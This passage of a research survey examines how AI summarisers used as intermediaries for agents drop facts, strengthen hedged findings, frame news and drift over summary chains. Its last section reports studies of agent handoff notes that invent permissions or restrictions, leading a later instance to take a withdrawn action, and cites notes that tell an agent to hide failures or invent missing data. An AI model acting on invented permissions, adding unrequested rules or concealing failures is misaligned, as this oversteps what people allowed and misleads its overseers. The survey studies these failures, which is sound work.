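A summary written for one goal was much better for that goal than a general summary, but three to seven points worse for the other goal. That trade-off suits an agent that knows what it needs, but not one that saves the summary and consults it later on a different question.

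In the full benchmark of 281 sources, DeepSeek answered 99 per cent of the questions when it had the uncompressed source. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the intermediary, that figure fell by about 42 points even when the goal was the right one, and by another 37 when the goal concerned something else. The first drop is partly due to the tight ten per cent length limit. Liu and colleagues cut off any output that exceeded it, so a model that wrote too much lost the end of its summary.

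Results were far worse when a goal counted as met only if every question about it was answered correctly. With the uncompressed source, 97 per cent of goals were met. At the 10 per cent limit, this fell to 15 per cent with GPT-6 Astra and 9 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5, and at the 5 per cent limit, to 6 and 3 per cent. An agent that asks a broad question and relies on the reply for several details should expect some of them to be missing, even with a strong intermediary.

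Some of what an agent needs may also be hard to put into a request. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) compares a search agent that summarises web pages itself with versions that use a separate summariser. The self-summarising agent scored 1.8 to 2.6 points higher on average. The difference is small, and it may come more from the agent's training, which included writing such summaries, than from anything missing from a request.

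### What the intermediary misses: KEEP-Bench

*KEEP-BENCH* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests what a model loses when a short text reaches it in full and the question covers everything that matters. The benchmark has 4,102 cases averaging about 3,100 tokens, and the general language models tested can take in at least 32,000. Each case pairs a question with a text whose evidence is easy to compress badly.

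In 900 cases, a name in the question could refer to two different things. One question asks how many seats the Grand Harmony Party has in the body to which a prime minister of Virelia is responsible. The text describes two countries called Virelia. In the Republic of Virelia, the prime minister is responsible to the Virelian Assembly, where the party has 175 seats. In the Federal State of Virelia, the prime minister is responsible to the Virelian Congress, where the party has 210. A faithful summary has to contain all four facts.

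In another 1,364 cases, one fact holds only under a stated condition. For example, one question is how many species of wildlife live where a plant called thornvine grows. The text places thornvine in the Virellian Highlands and gives a figure of 45,000 species, but that figure comes from one investigator's survey in the last century, and other surveys produced different numbers. A summary that gives the figure without mentioning the survey leaves out the condition.

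The remaining 1,838 cases ask open questions about science or policy, and the text gives some answers far more space than others. One question is about the time limits for returning something bought online. Several passages cover the 14-day right in the European Union, the seven-day rule in China, and Japan's narrower rules. The summary must also include Australia, where shoppers have no automatic right to return goods just because they changed their minds, even though this appears in only one sentence of a passage otherwise about the EU.

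The team invented the names in the first two groups so that a model could not fill a gap from memory. They broke the evidence for each question into propositions, short statements that make sense on their own, and had GPT-5.2 judge whether the summary preserved each one. Its decisions matched human judgements in 93 per cent of 300 sampled cases.

Their main measure is All Proposition Recall, or All-Rec. Let *z*ᵢ be 1 if the summary states proposition *i* or clearly implies it, and 0 if the proposition is missing or contradicted. For a case with *n* propositions,

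All-Rec = *z*₁ × *z*₂ × … × *z*ₙ.

A summary with three of the four facts about Virelia scores 0, the same as an empty one. The final score, All-Rec, is the share of cases in which the summary kept every required fact. If a model kept each of four facts 90 per cent of the time, independently, its All-Rec would be only 66 per cent. This strictness is appropriate because the team chose propositions that a reader needs for a complete and correct answer.

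The next table gives All-Rec as a percentage for some of the 17 systems. GPT-5.4-mini's overall figure is a weighted average of its results in the four groups.

| System | Two referents | Condition | Minority answers, science | Minority answers, policy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.6 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 65.8 | 66.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.8 | 70.0 | 45.5 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.9 | 37.0 | 60.3 | 22.6 | 38.7 |
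| Qwen3-8B | 23.8 | 29.3 | 15.2 | 29.8 | 24.7 |
| BRIEF-Pro | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| EXIT | 3.0 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 6.3 |

Gemma 4 31B, the best model with openly available weights, lost something necessary in a third of cases, and Haiku 4.5 did so in nearly two-fifths. The team also tested four dedicated compressors, which are systems built to shorten text for another model, including BRIEF-Pro and EXIT, and none reached 10 per cent.

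A careless prompt can't explain these results. For questions with two referents, the prompt told the general language models to preserve every possible interpretation and the evidence for it. For conditional facts, it warned them not to omit the condition. For open questions, it asked them to cover as many distinct perspectives as possible. The models also saw worked examples of good summaries. When the team removed the examples but kept the warnings, Gemma 4 31B fell from 71 to 45 per cent on conditional facts.

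Ordinary intermediaries get less help, because a web tool uses one prompt for every page and nobody knows in advance whether a page contains a second referent or a lone dissenting sentence. The prompt in *DeepVoyager-VL* tells the summariser to preserve qualifications, which is better than nothing. But a similar instruction was not enough in KEEP-Bench, where Haiku 4.5 lost the condition in 16 per cent of the conditional cases and GPT-5.4-mini lost it in half.

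However, the cases are deliberately difficult, so a typical web page would probably cause fewer failures. The team also tested no large proprietary models, though this matters less because intermediaries are often small models, as in Claude Code.

The differences between groups matter as much as the overall scores. Haiku 4.5 did twice as well as GPT-5.4-mini on questions with two referents, but clearly worse on minority answers in science. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 60 to 23 per cent when the open questions moved from science to policy. To estimate its intermediary's miss rate, an agent therefore needs to measure it separately for each kind of evidence, because a rate measured on one kind may be badly wrong for another.

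Systems also fail in different ways. EXIT copies sentences from the source, while BRIEF-Pro writes its own. Man and colleagues looked at 2,540 cases with two referents or minority answers in which both systems failed. EXIT kept material from more than one interpretation or viewpoint, but not all of them, in 70 per cent of these cases, while BRIEF-Pro kept material from only one in 62 per cent. The second kind of failure is harder for a downstream agent to notice, because a coherent account of one viewpoint gives little sign that there was another.

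Better models leave smaller gaps, which can be harder to notice because a summary missing one of several facts looks much more like a complete one. In 991 cases where all four Gemma models failed, the smallest model missed exactly one proposition 16 per cent of the time and at least four 25 per cent of the time. The largest missed exactly one in 61 per cent of these cases and at least four in 6 per cent.

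The team also measured efficiency by dividing All-Rec by the computation each openly available model used and taking the square root. By this measure, the most efficient models in each family had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, but they kept all the evidence in only 19 to 25 per cent of cases. A developer who chooses an intermediary for efficiency alone may get one that usually leaves out something the agent needs.

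### Length, position and distance

KEEP-Bench limits the number of sentences in each summary. The default limit is two sentences for each reasoning step, or two for each viewpoint plus one extra. KEEP-Bench also includes tests at half and double this limit.

For the three strongest models, All-Rec rose by an average of 33 points between the shortest length limit and the longest. Haiku 4.5's score on conditional facts rose from 41 to 70 to 88 per cent as its average summary grew from 59 to 122 to 251 tokens. An instruction to answer concisely, like the one in the WebFetch template that Shilkov recorded, may save only a hundred tokens and lose the condition that makes a claim true.

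The three weakest models gained only 4 points. Extra space helps only if the model has identified what it needs to keep. BRIEF-Pro rose from 8 to 64 per cent on conditional facts but only from 0 to 1 per cent on questions with two referents, because it usually wrote about one referent and left out the other, however much room it had.

The position of evidence in the source also affects what the summary leaves out, though less. The team tested three smaller models on 400 of the cases with two referents, moving the passages about each referent to different places in the text. When about half the text separated the two sets of passages, All-Rec was 2.5 to 8.7 points lower than when they were next to each other. When the sets were at opposite ends, it was about 5 points lower for two models and 1 point higher for the third. The models were also more likely to keep whichever referent came first,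 by 3 to 11 points in most arrangements.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports a similar but weak preference for the beginning of a text. The average similarity between summaries and their sources was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning of the source, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle, and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. Similarity to the beginning exceeded similarity to the middle by at least 5 per cent in only about 4 to 8 per cent of texts.

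*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) cites other work in which many models were most likely to leave out material from the middle of a source. Man and colleagues found no consistent advantage for material at the beginning, middle or end of a text, but their texts were short, and the weakness in the middle may appear only in much longer ones.

### Why a correct answer can hide an omission

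Researchers usually test a compressed text by giving it to another model and checking that model's answers. This method is convenient but can miss a serious omission, because the model may still answer correctly from prior knowledge, by guessing from the options, or by reasoning that doesn't need the missing fact.

A model can answer some questions about papers without reading them. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant built at Leipzig University and tested on 199 multiple-choice questions about biology papers. The underlying model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered 39 per cent correctly with no documents. If an intermediary had removed every result from those papers, the score might still have looked like partial success. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by discarding any question that one of four models could answer without the source, but DeepSeek could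 still answer 6 per cent of the remaining questions without it.

One case in KEEP-Bench shows how an omission can pass unnoticed even without help from memory. The question is which county contains Lirion, a community in the state where the series *Midnight Spotlight* takes place. In the text, a drama series with that title is set in Virelia, and a documentary series with the same title is set in Nocturnia. Each state has its own Lirion, in a different county.

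Gemma 4 31B's summary named both states and both counties, so a reader could give both correct answers. But it dropped the words "drama" and "documentary", so it described a single series with two conflicting settings. An agent that later needed to know where the documentary takes place could not have learned it from this summary. GPT-5.4-mini made the same mistake, and only Haiku 4.5, of the 16 systems compared on this case, kept all four facts. All-Rec fails Gemma's summary, which would have passed a test of the final answer.

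A downstream model's answers can get much worse when it can't make up for what a summary leaves out. In a pilot study, Man and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 200 questions with two referents, using three texts for each question: the full text, a compressed version that kept every proposition, and a compressed version that did not. The model gave both correct answers 94 per cent of the time from the full text, 96 per cent from the compressed versions that kept every proposition, and 11.5 per cent from those that did not.

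Compression itself did no harm here, since the faithful versions worked as well as the originals. The drop with unfaithful versions is probably larger than it would be with a good intermediary, because those versions could come from any of the 17 systems, and the weakest systems fail most often and tend to lose more when they do. The team also had to choose questions on which at least one system had succeeded.

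### What omissions cost

An omission is less dangerous if the downstream model can detect it. An early version of the Leipzig assistant summarised each retrieved passage before passing it to the model that wrote the answer. The summaries dropped the numbers needed to answer the questions. The answering model detected that the information was missing and declined to answer, so the summaries caused more abstentions instead of more errors.

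Fischer and colleagues replaced this design with an agent that reads the full text, and accuracy rose from 0.497 to 0.864. Besides working without summaries, the new agent reads a whole paper that the main model has named, instead of passages returned by a search, and it has to quote a supporting sentence or decline to answer. The group had also replaced the encoder that matches questions to papers, and accuracy rose by 0.075 over that period. If the 0.497 was measured before that switch, part of the gain came from better search.

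A more useful comparison is a trial that supplied the full text instead of summaries, in which accuracy reached 0.82. This trial also removed the need to find the right passage, so it doesn't isolate the effect of summarising either. But most of the improvement had appeared by then, and the team had seen that the numbers were missing from the summaries, so the summaries probably caused much of the loss.

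Summaries seem especially likely to leave out numbers. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summarisers discard exact values, exceptions and fine distinctions first, because they favour broad patterns. In its example, a summary describes the cancer drug erlotinib as effective against several related enzymes. This is broadly right, but it omits the doses that separate a strong effect from a weak one.

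Agents lose information in a similar way when they summarise their own work to free space. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) had current models compress an agent's working context to 10 per cent of its length, then tested whether the agent could continue the task. Across search, coding and office tasks, scores ranged from 46.0 to 68.5 per cent, depending on which model did the compressing. Agents also fail some tasks with their full history, so compression does not explain every failure.

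A missing caveat is harder to detect than a missing number, because the claim that remains looks complete. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using 300 quarterly filings from large American companies. GPT-5.4-mini cut the management's discussion of results to about 4 per cent of its length. Two other models then judged, from either the full text or the summary, whether the outlook for the company's shares was good, neutral or bad. Their verdict changed in 31.5 per cent of filings when they read the summary instead of the full text, compared with 7 per cent when they read the full text a second time.

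To find out why, Lee and colleagues split the filings into separate facts and labelled each one as headline or context. Headline facts carried the main message, and context facts were the caveats, comparisons and offsetting details needed to interpret it. Context facts made up 25 per cent of the facts in the filings but only 9 per cent of those in the summaries.

They then added some of the missing facts back to the summaries that had changed a verdict. Adding context restored the original verdict in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 16 to 19 per cent when they added the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. Missing context therefore explains part of the change, but most verdicts stayed changed after they put it back. The effect was weaker in transcripts of earnings calls, which were shorter and lost less context.

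The study used general summaries, not query-conditioned ones. It also treats the verdict from the full text as the standard, although that verdict may be wrong about the shares. The comparison is still the right one for an agent that relies on an intermediary, because it shows how often the agent would have reached a different conclusion by reading the source. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) calls a dropped fact an irreversible loss, since no later question to the summary can recover it. The agent could return to the source, but it has no reason to if the summary seems complete.

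## How does the summary alter what it keeps?

A summary can change the facts it keeps. An intermediary may add a detail that the page does not contain, turn a cautious finding into a firm one, or describe a dull event as a scandal. Researchers can catch invented details by comparing a summary with its source. Changes in strength and emphasis are harder to catch because each statement in the summary may be defensible.

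### Checking a summary claim by claim

The usual test of faithfulness splits a summary into separate claims and checks each one against the source. For example, the summary "In a 2019 trial, yields rose by 12 per cent on irrigated plots" contains two claims, that a trial took place in 2019 and that yields on irrigated plots rose by 12 per cent in that trial. Each claim has to make sense alone, because a judge given only "yields rose by 12 per cent" would be checking a broader claim than the summary made.

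The judge then decides whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. This can be a person, a general language model with instructions, or a smaller model trained for exactly this comparison, which computer scientists call natural language inference. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the source supports claim *i* and 0 if it does not. The faithfulness score of a summary with *n* claims is

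(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*.

Faithfulness scores check the summary's claims against the source, so a summary of one correct sentence gets a perfect score, however much it leaves out. All-Rec, the measure in KEEP-Bench, works in the opposite direction, from the facts in the source to the summary.

Some unsupported claims are harmless to a human reader, such as the statement that Paris is in France in a summary of a page about the Louvre. Annotators therefore sometimes separate additions that general knowledge confirms from those that are false or contradict the page. The true additions matter more to an agent than to a human reader, because the agent may count them as evidence from the page.

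### How often summaries contain unsupported claims

The software company Vectara runs a widely cited leaderboard that scores whole summaries. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, with instructions to use only the passage, infer nothing, keep the passage's tone and stay within 20 per cent of its length. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, the term for content that a model has made up.

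When Vectara introduced this set of articles in late 2025, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, had a rate of 13.6 per cent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10 per cent. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) gives rates of 10.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. This is a secondhand report of the leaderboard, and Google and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

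These percentages are the share of summaries that contain at least one error. If a summary makes ten claims and errors occur independently, a 10 per cent error rate for summaries corresponds to about 1 per cent for claims. An agent that needs only one particular fact therefore faces a lower risk than the reported percentage, while an agent that relies on the whole summary faces the full risk.

A small model ranked first for its low hallucination rate, but this doesn't show that the many small models used as intermediaries summarize reliably. A model that copies a few sentences closely will rarely invent anything and can still omit something the reader needs, as KEEP-Bench found small models often did.

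The detector makes mistakes too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper from Vectara, reports that both trained detectors and general models used as judges still struggle to identify hallucinations. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones. If it flags 10 summaries out of 100, about 7 of the 100 are bad and it has caught about 5 of them, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms. To improve detection, the paper proposes FaithJudge, which shows the judging model a few other summaries of the same source, with errors marked by people, before it judges a new one.

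Two other tests from 2026 come closer to what an intermediary does, because each summary or answer serves a particular reader or question. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. Unsupported claims were the most serious failing in all three models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) covers questions about documents, including trap questions meant to draw out invented answers. With 32,000 tokens of text, only 7 of 35 models fabricated answers to fewer than 10 per cent of the traps, and 17 did so for more than 25 per cent. Most were open models that newer releases have overtaken, but their rates vary so widely that a developer can't assume a typical rate for an untested intermediary.

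### Summaries that pass and still mislead

"Yields rose by 12 per cent on irrigated plots" passes any claim-by-claim check, because the page supports it. But the reader believes the fertiliser works because of what the sentence leaves out, and the check doesn't test that belief.

A summary's word order can mislead even when nothing is missing. In one experiment in *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), a better summariser nearly always kept the wording that marked a claim's status, but it often put the claim first and the caveat last. Downstream models still approved risky actions in over 40 per cent of cases.

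In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) collected 15,499 summaries that 27 systems had written of BBC news articles, to measure how often summaries slant a story. Each summary in the dataset, XSum, is meant to be a single sentence, so the system has to choose what to emphasize. One human summary reports a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A system's summary of the same article describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over its meat products. Pastorino and Moosavi consider both compatible with the facts, but only the system's summary adds a judgement about them.

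A jury of three OpenAI models labelled each summary, by majority vote, as framed or not framed. A summary counted as framed if it presented the article through an identifiable interpretation, for instance by using loaded words, assigning blame or emphasising selectively. An expert in linguistics also labelled 320 of the summaries and settled uncertain cases with a second expert. Cohen's kappa between the jury's labels and the experts' was about 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

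The experts confirmed 77.8 per cent of the jury's "framed" labels, and judged 16.3 per cent of its "not framed" summaries to be framed after all. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two shares to correct the jury's counts. If the jury labels a share *p* of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is

0.778*p* + 0.163(1 − *p*).

The correction therefore limits every system's score to between 16.3 and 77.8 per cent, and shrinks a 10-point gap in the jury's labels to about 6 points. It also applies the same adjustment to every system and topic. If the jury finds framing more readily in fluent prose, the corrected rates for the larger models will still be too high.

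With that correction, about 53 per cent of human-written summaries of political news counted as framed, as did 31 per cent of those about health and science. Nearly all the more capable models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many exceeded it on health and science. Smaller models often fell below the human rate, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. The tendency to frame is not fixed, since models trained on XSum's own summaries had rates roughly 8 to 19 points lower.

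The summaries are compared with what people wrote about the same articles. A summary may have taken its slant from the article, so the framing rate does not measure how often summaries distort. The systems are also old, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and the Claude models of the same period.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured how often summaries changed the framing of their sources. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted a change whenever the two labels differed. On 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, the label changed in 14.5 to 16 per cent of cases for GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small Llama models, and in 34.5 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. On 1,000 news interviews, it changed in 21.9 to 26.2 per cent of cases across the four models.

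Few of these changes were reversals. With reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so the summaries mostly made customers sound less enthusiastic. With interviews, the changes went in both directions between neutral and negative, somewhat more often towards neutral. The percentages may overstate the problem, because a source near the border between two labels could change category with little change in tone, or because GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent. All four models are now several generations old.

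Sentiment is also a crude measure of framing. The sentence about the fertiliser is equally positive without the word "irrigated", so this method cannot detect the omission, which would badly mislead an agent deciding whether to recommend the product for dry land.

### How a finding gets stronger

Suppose a page contains the sentence "In 2019, the fertiliser appeared to raise yields on 40 irrigated plots by about 12 per cent." It could lose its hedge, its sample and its date in turn:

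1. In 2019, the fertiliser raised yields on 40 irrigated plots by 12 per cent.
2. In 2019, the fertiliser raised yields by 12 per cent.
3. The fertiliser raises yields by 12 per cent.

A strict judge would reject the first version, because appearing to raise yields is not the same as raising them. A judge might well accept the second, since the fertiliser did raise yields somewhere in 2019. Each version differs only slightly from the one before it, but the last is a prediction about any field in any year.

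Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured changes of this kind. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Most of the summaries were of abstracts. They called a conclusion generalised if it described whole groups without numbers or limits, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

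In one case, the original reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and added the word "safe".

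The next table gives the percentage of summaries of the same 100 medical abstracts that had a generalised conclusion. Twenty per cent of the abstracts themselves had one.

| Model | Simple request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
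| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model tested with that request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the abstracts, the request nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant think of one. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model's choice of words as predictable as possible, cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76 per cent compared with a setting of 0.7.

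The paper concludes that Claude models did not overgeneralise, but the evidence for this is weak in the case of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its summaries doubled the share of generalised conclusions from 20 to 40 per cent, an increase that just missed statistical significance. ChatGPT-4.5, with 41 per cent, just reached significance, so the paper lists it among the models that overgeneralise.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with summaries by medical experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If a fifth of the experts' summaries had generalised, odds 4.85 times as high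 would mean that 55 per cent of the models' summaries did, not 97 per cent.

The definition of generalisation is broad, which affects what the numbers mean. Changing "coffee did not increase" certain irregular heartbeats to "coffee does not increase" them counts as a generalisation, though many editors would make that change without thinking about it. Peters and Chin-Yee did not examine whether other evidence justified the broader claims. The change still removes information for a downstream agent, which can no longer tell that the claim rests on one sample at one time.

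A later paper, *Generics in science communication* (2026), found that language models rated scientific conclusions in this general form more highly than either laypeople or experts did. If a model rates "the drug is effective" as more credible than a scientist would, that could explain why its summaries leave out the limits.

Some caution may also be lost before the intermediary reads the text. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. The timing is consistent with researchers writing with models that remove hedges, but does not prove that this caused the drop. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) finds hedges in nearly every article in most fields, so an intermediary that drops them will change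 the strength of almost any finding it reports.

### Assistants that answer news questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, an association of public broadcasters), is one of the largest international studies of how AI assistants handle the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising (adding a point of view that the source did not contain).

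Forty-five per cent of answers had at least one significant problem. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, followed by problems with accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. Gemini raised the sourcing figure, with problems in 72 per cent of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24 per cent. Accuracy problems varied much less, affecting between 18 and 22 per cent of answers for all four assistants.

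The figures cover the whole process from search to answer, so they don't measure how often summarisers distort a page. An assistant that summarises the right page perfectly still has a sourcing problem if it links to the wrong one. Some accuracy errors came from old pages. Copilot, for example, used a 2006 article to report that a vaccine trial was under way.

The altered quotations are clearer evidence, because the journalists could compare them with the source word for word. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 per cent had significant problems with it. The BBC had quoted a union leader who said her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions". An agent that treats quotation marks as a sign of exact copying would have been wrong about her words but roughly right about her meaning. In another answer, ChatGPT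 changed the meaning of a criticism that it reported without quotation marks. It wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked experience, where the Spanish broadcaster's article had suggested that he lacked preparation.

The assistants also rarely admitted that they didn't know, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation where a good reporter would have described the limits of what anyone knew.

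The BBC had run a smaller test six months earlier. Among answers that used its material, the share with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two tests. The first test used paid versions of some assistants and the second only free ones, so the underlying improvement may be larger, though the questions differed too. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered an EBU event in July 2026, still gave the figures from 2025. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) describes more recent audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement.

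### Summaries of summaries

A subagent may summarise pages that an intermediary has already summarised, and an orchestrator may then condense the subagent's report. In experiments, some errors grow along such chains, some persist unchanged, and some properties of the text drift for a while and then settle.

People also distort what they summarise. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), participants summarised accounts of scientific studies, each working from the previous person's summary. The chains damaged outcomes and conclusions more than side details such as a study's duration, and often moved less important material to the front.

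Language models can do much better when their job is to copy. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave models short work briefs containing twelve facts, such as who was responsible for a task and by when. Each model rewrote the brief for the next, over six steps. With a strong model, at least 97.3 per cent of the facts remained at the end, whether the messages were in prose or a structured format. Most of the loss happened at the first step, when the model put the brief into the required format. In the worst format, recall was about 97.3 per cent after one step and stayed there. If the model had lost the same share at every step, only 85 per cent of the facts would have remained.

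A weak model with 1.5 billion parameters did keep losing facts. Between 61 and 82 per cent of them remained after six steps, depending on the format. In free prose, the share fell by about 22 percentage points between the first step and the last.

Zeng then replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the weak model's chains. The wrong name was still there three steps later in 83 to 100 per cent of cases. No later model could have repaired it, because nothing else in the brief implied the right name. The error did not detectably damage the other eleven facts.

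Errors can spread when later steps calculate with them. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), for example, plants a $7 mistake in the first subtotal of a list of purchases. One type of compressed memory keeps the running total and discards the purchases, so every later total includes the mistake. No one can work out the right answer from that memory alone.

The good results for strong models depend on the task. Zeng's models were told to reissue the complete brief. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) similarly argues that an earlier rumour experiment showed high fidelity because its agents were told to pass the message on as accurately as possible. Zeng also cites a study in which each stage of delegation had to transform the material, and accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages. Real research agents select material as well as copy it. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026)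 found that when a search returned just one result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn only 57 per cent of the time.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that distortion builds up as models translate a text back and forth, and that longer chains and more languages often make it worse. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), models passed texts from one to the next, and the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length drifted towards stable levels called attractors. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. A bias in tone too small to notice in one summary can therefore determine a text's tone after it has been summarized repeatedly.

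When a model repeatedly rewrites its own output, the wording can stop changing. If the model always picks the most probable next word, the same input always produces the same output, so a text that comes back unchanged will never change again. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that chains of rewrites run this way typically end in such a fixed text or a short loop of texts. With more random choices, they can keep diverging. A stable text may still be inaccurate. "The fertiliser raises yields by 12 per cent" would probably survive many more retellings than the sentence it came from, because its qualifications have already been removed.

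Summaries may lose the most when the material is still unfinished. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. An agent that knew nothing almost always failed, while 300 characters of well-written rules were enough for an agent to succeed. Liu compared a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played once and passed only a 300-character note to the next.

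All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight games, the chain had reached about the level the single agent reached after four, and between 19 and 48 per cent of the benefit of experience had been lost. Liu then tested where the loss arose. It disappeared when each new agent received the complete record, so changing agents did not cause it. When the 300-character limit stayed but the writer could consult the record of every earlier game, 70 to 82 per cent of the loss was recovered in the worlds where it was largest, at least for the stronger models. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the notes then contained 47 per cent of a world's rules, up from 24 per cent.

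So most of the loss comes from writing each note from the previous one, and the rest comes from the length limit. A rule may become visible only when someone compares several games. If the first writer leaves out an odd event because it seems meaningless, the third writer can't connect it with a similar one. A research agent that keeps a running summary of the pages it reads has the same problem when a pattern spans several pages.

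### Notes that invent permissions

Agents also write summaries for themselves. When a long task fills the context window, the agent condenses its history into a note, and a fresh instance continues from it. These handoff notes are not query-conditioned, because the agent writes them under a fixed instruction rather than to answer a question about a source. They are still relevant because the fresh instance, like a downstream agent, has only the summary to rely on.

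Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, checked whether such notes contain permissions or restrictions that the record contradicts. The agents did office and coding tasks in a simulated environment, where a ledger recorded which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to approval. In one task, Ben Mehta approved the renaming of a folder and later withdrew his approval. According to the note, he had approved it on one condition. The next instance renamed the folder in two of four runs, and in none when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler.

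Unsupported restrictions and permissions were uncommon. On tasks set aside for testing, two AI readers confirmed an unsupported restriction in 1.2 per cent of notes by Qwen3-8B and 2.4 per cent by gpt-oss-20b. They confirmed an unsupported permission in 0.1 and 1.3 per cent, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers saw only notes that a rule-based filter had flagged, and human checkers confirmed errors more often than they did.

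False permissions seem to do harm. Across two sets of reruns, removing them cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, and agents with the full history took none. Chu pooled those sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. The evidence on false restrictions is weak. In Chu's preplanned test, removing them did not significantly change how often the next instance asked for confirmation, and a follow-up's positive result was fragile.

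Both models in these tests are small, and the next instance never saw the user's original request, so it probably relied more on the note than a commercial agent would. But the problem also occurs beyond small models in artificial tasks. Chu cites OpenAI's accounts of notes written during training, including one in which a model obeyed restrictions that its predecessor had made up. In another report, OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15 per cent of one model's notes and 0.27 per cent of another's.

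Many of the invented restrictions began as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent's earlier reasoning had linked the action with approval, often in words such as "I might need approval". In the note, that guess could become a definite next step, such as requesting approval before publishing. The system prompt had told the agents that some actions need approval, without naming any. Chu replaced that sentence with one that limited the requirement to actions named in the rules or the user's request. Unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent of notes on the test tasks, and the agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

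## How does the wording of the request shape what comes back?

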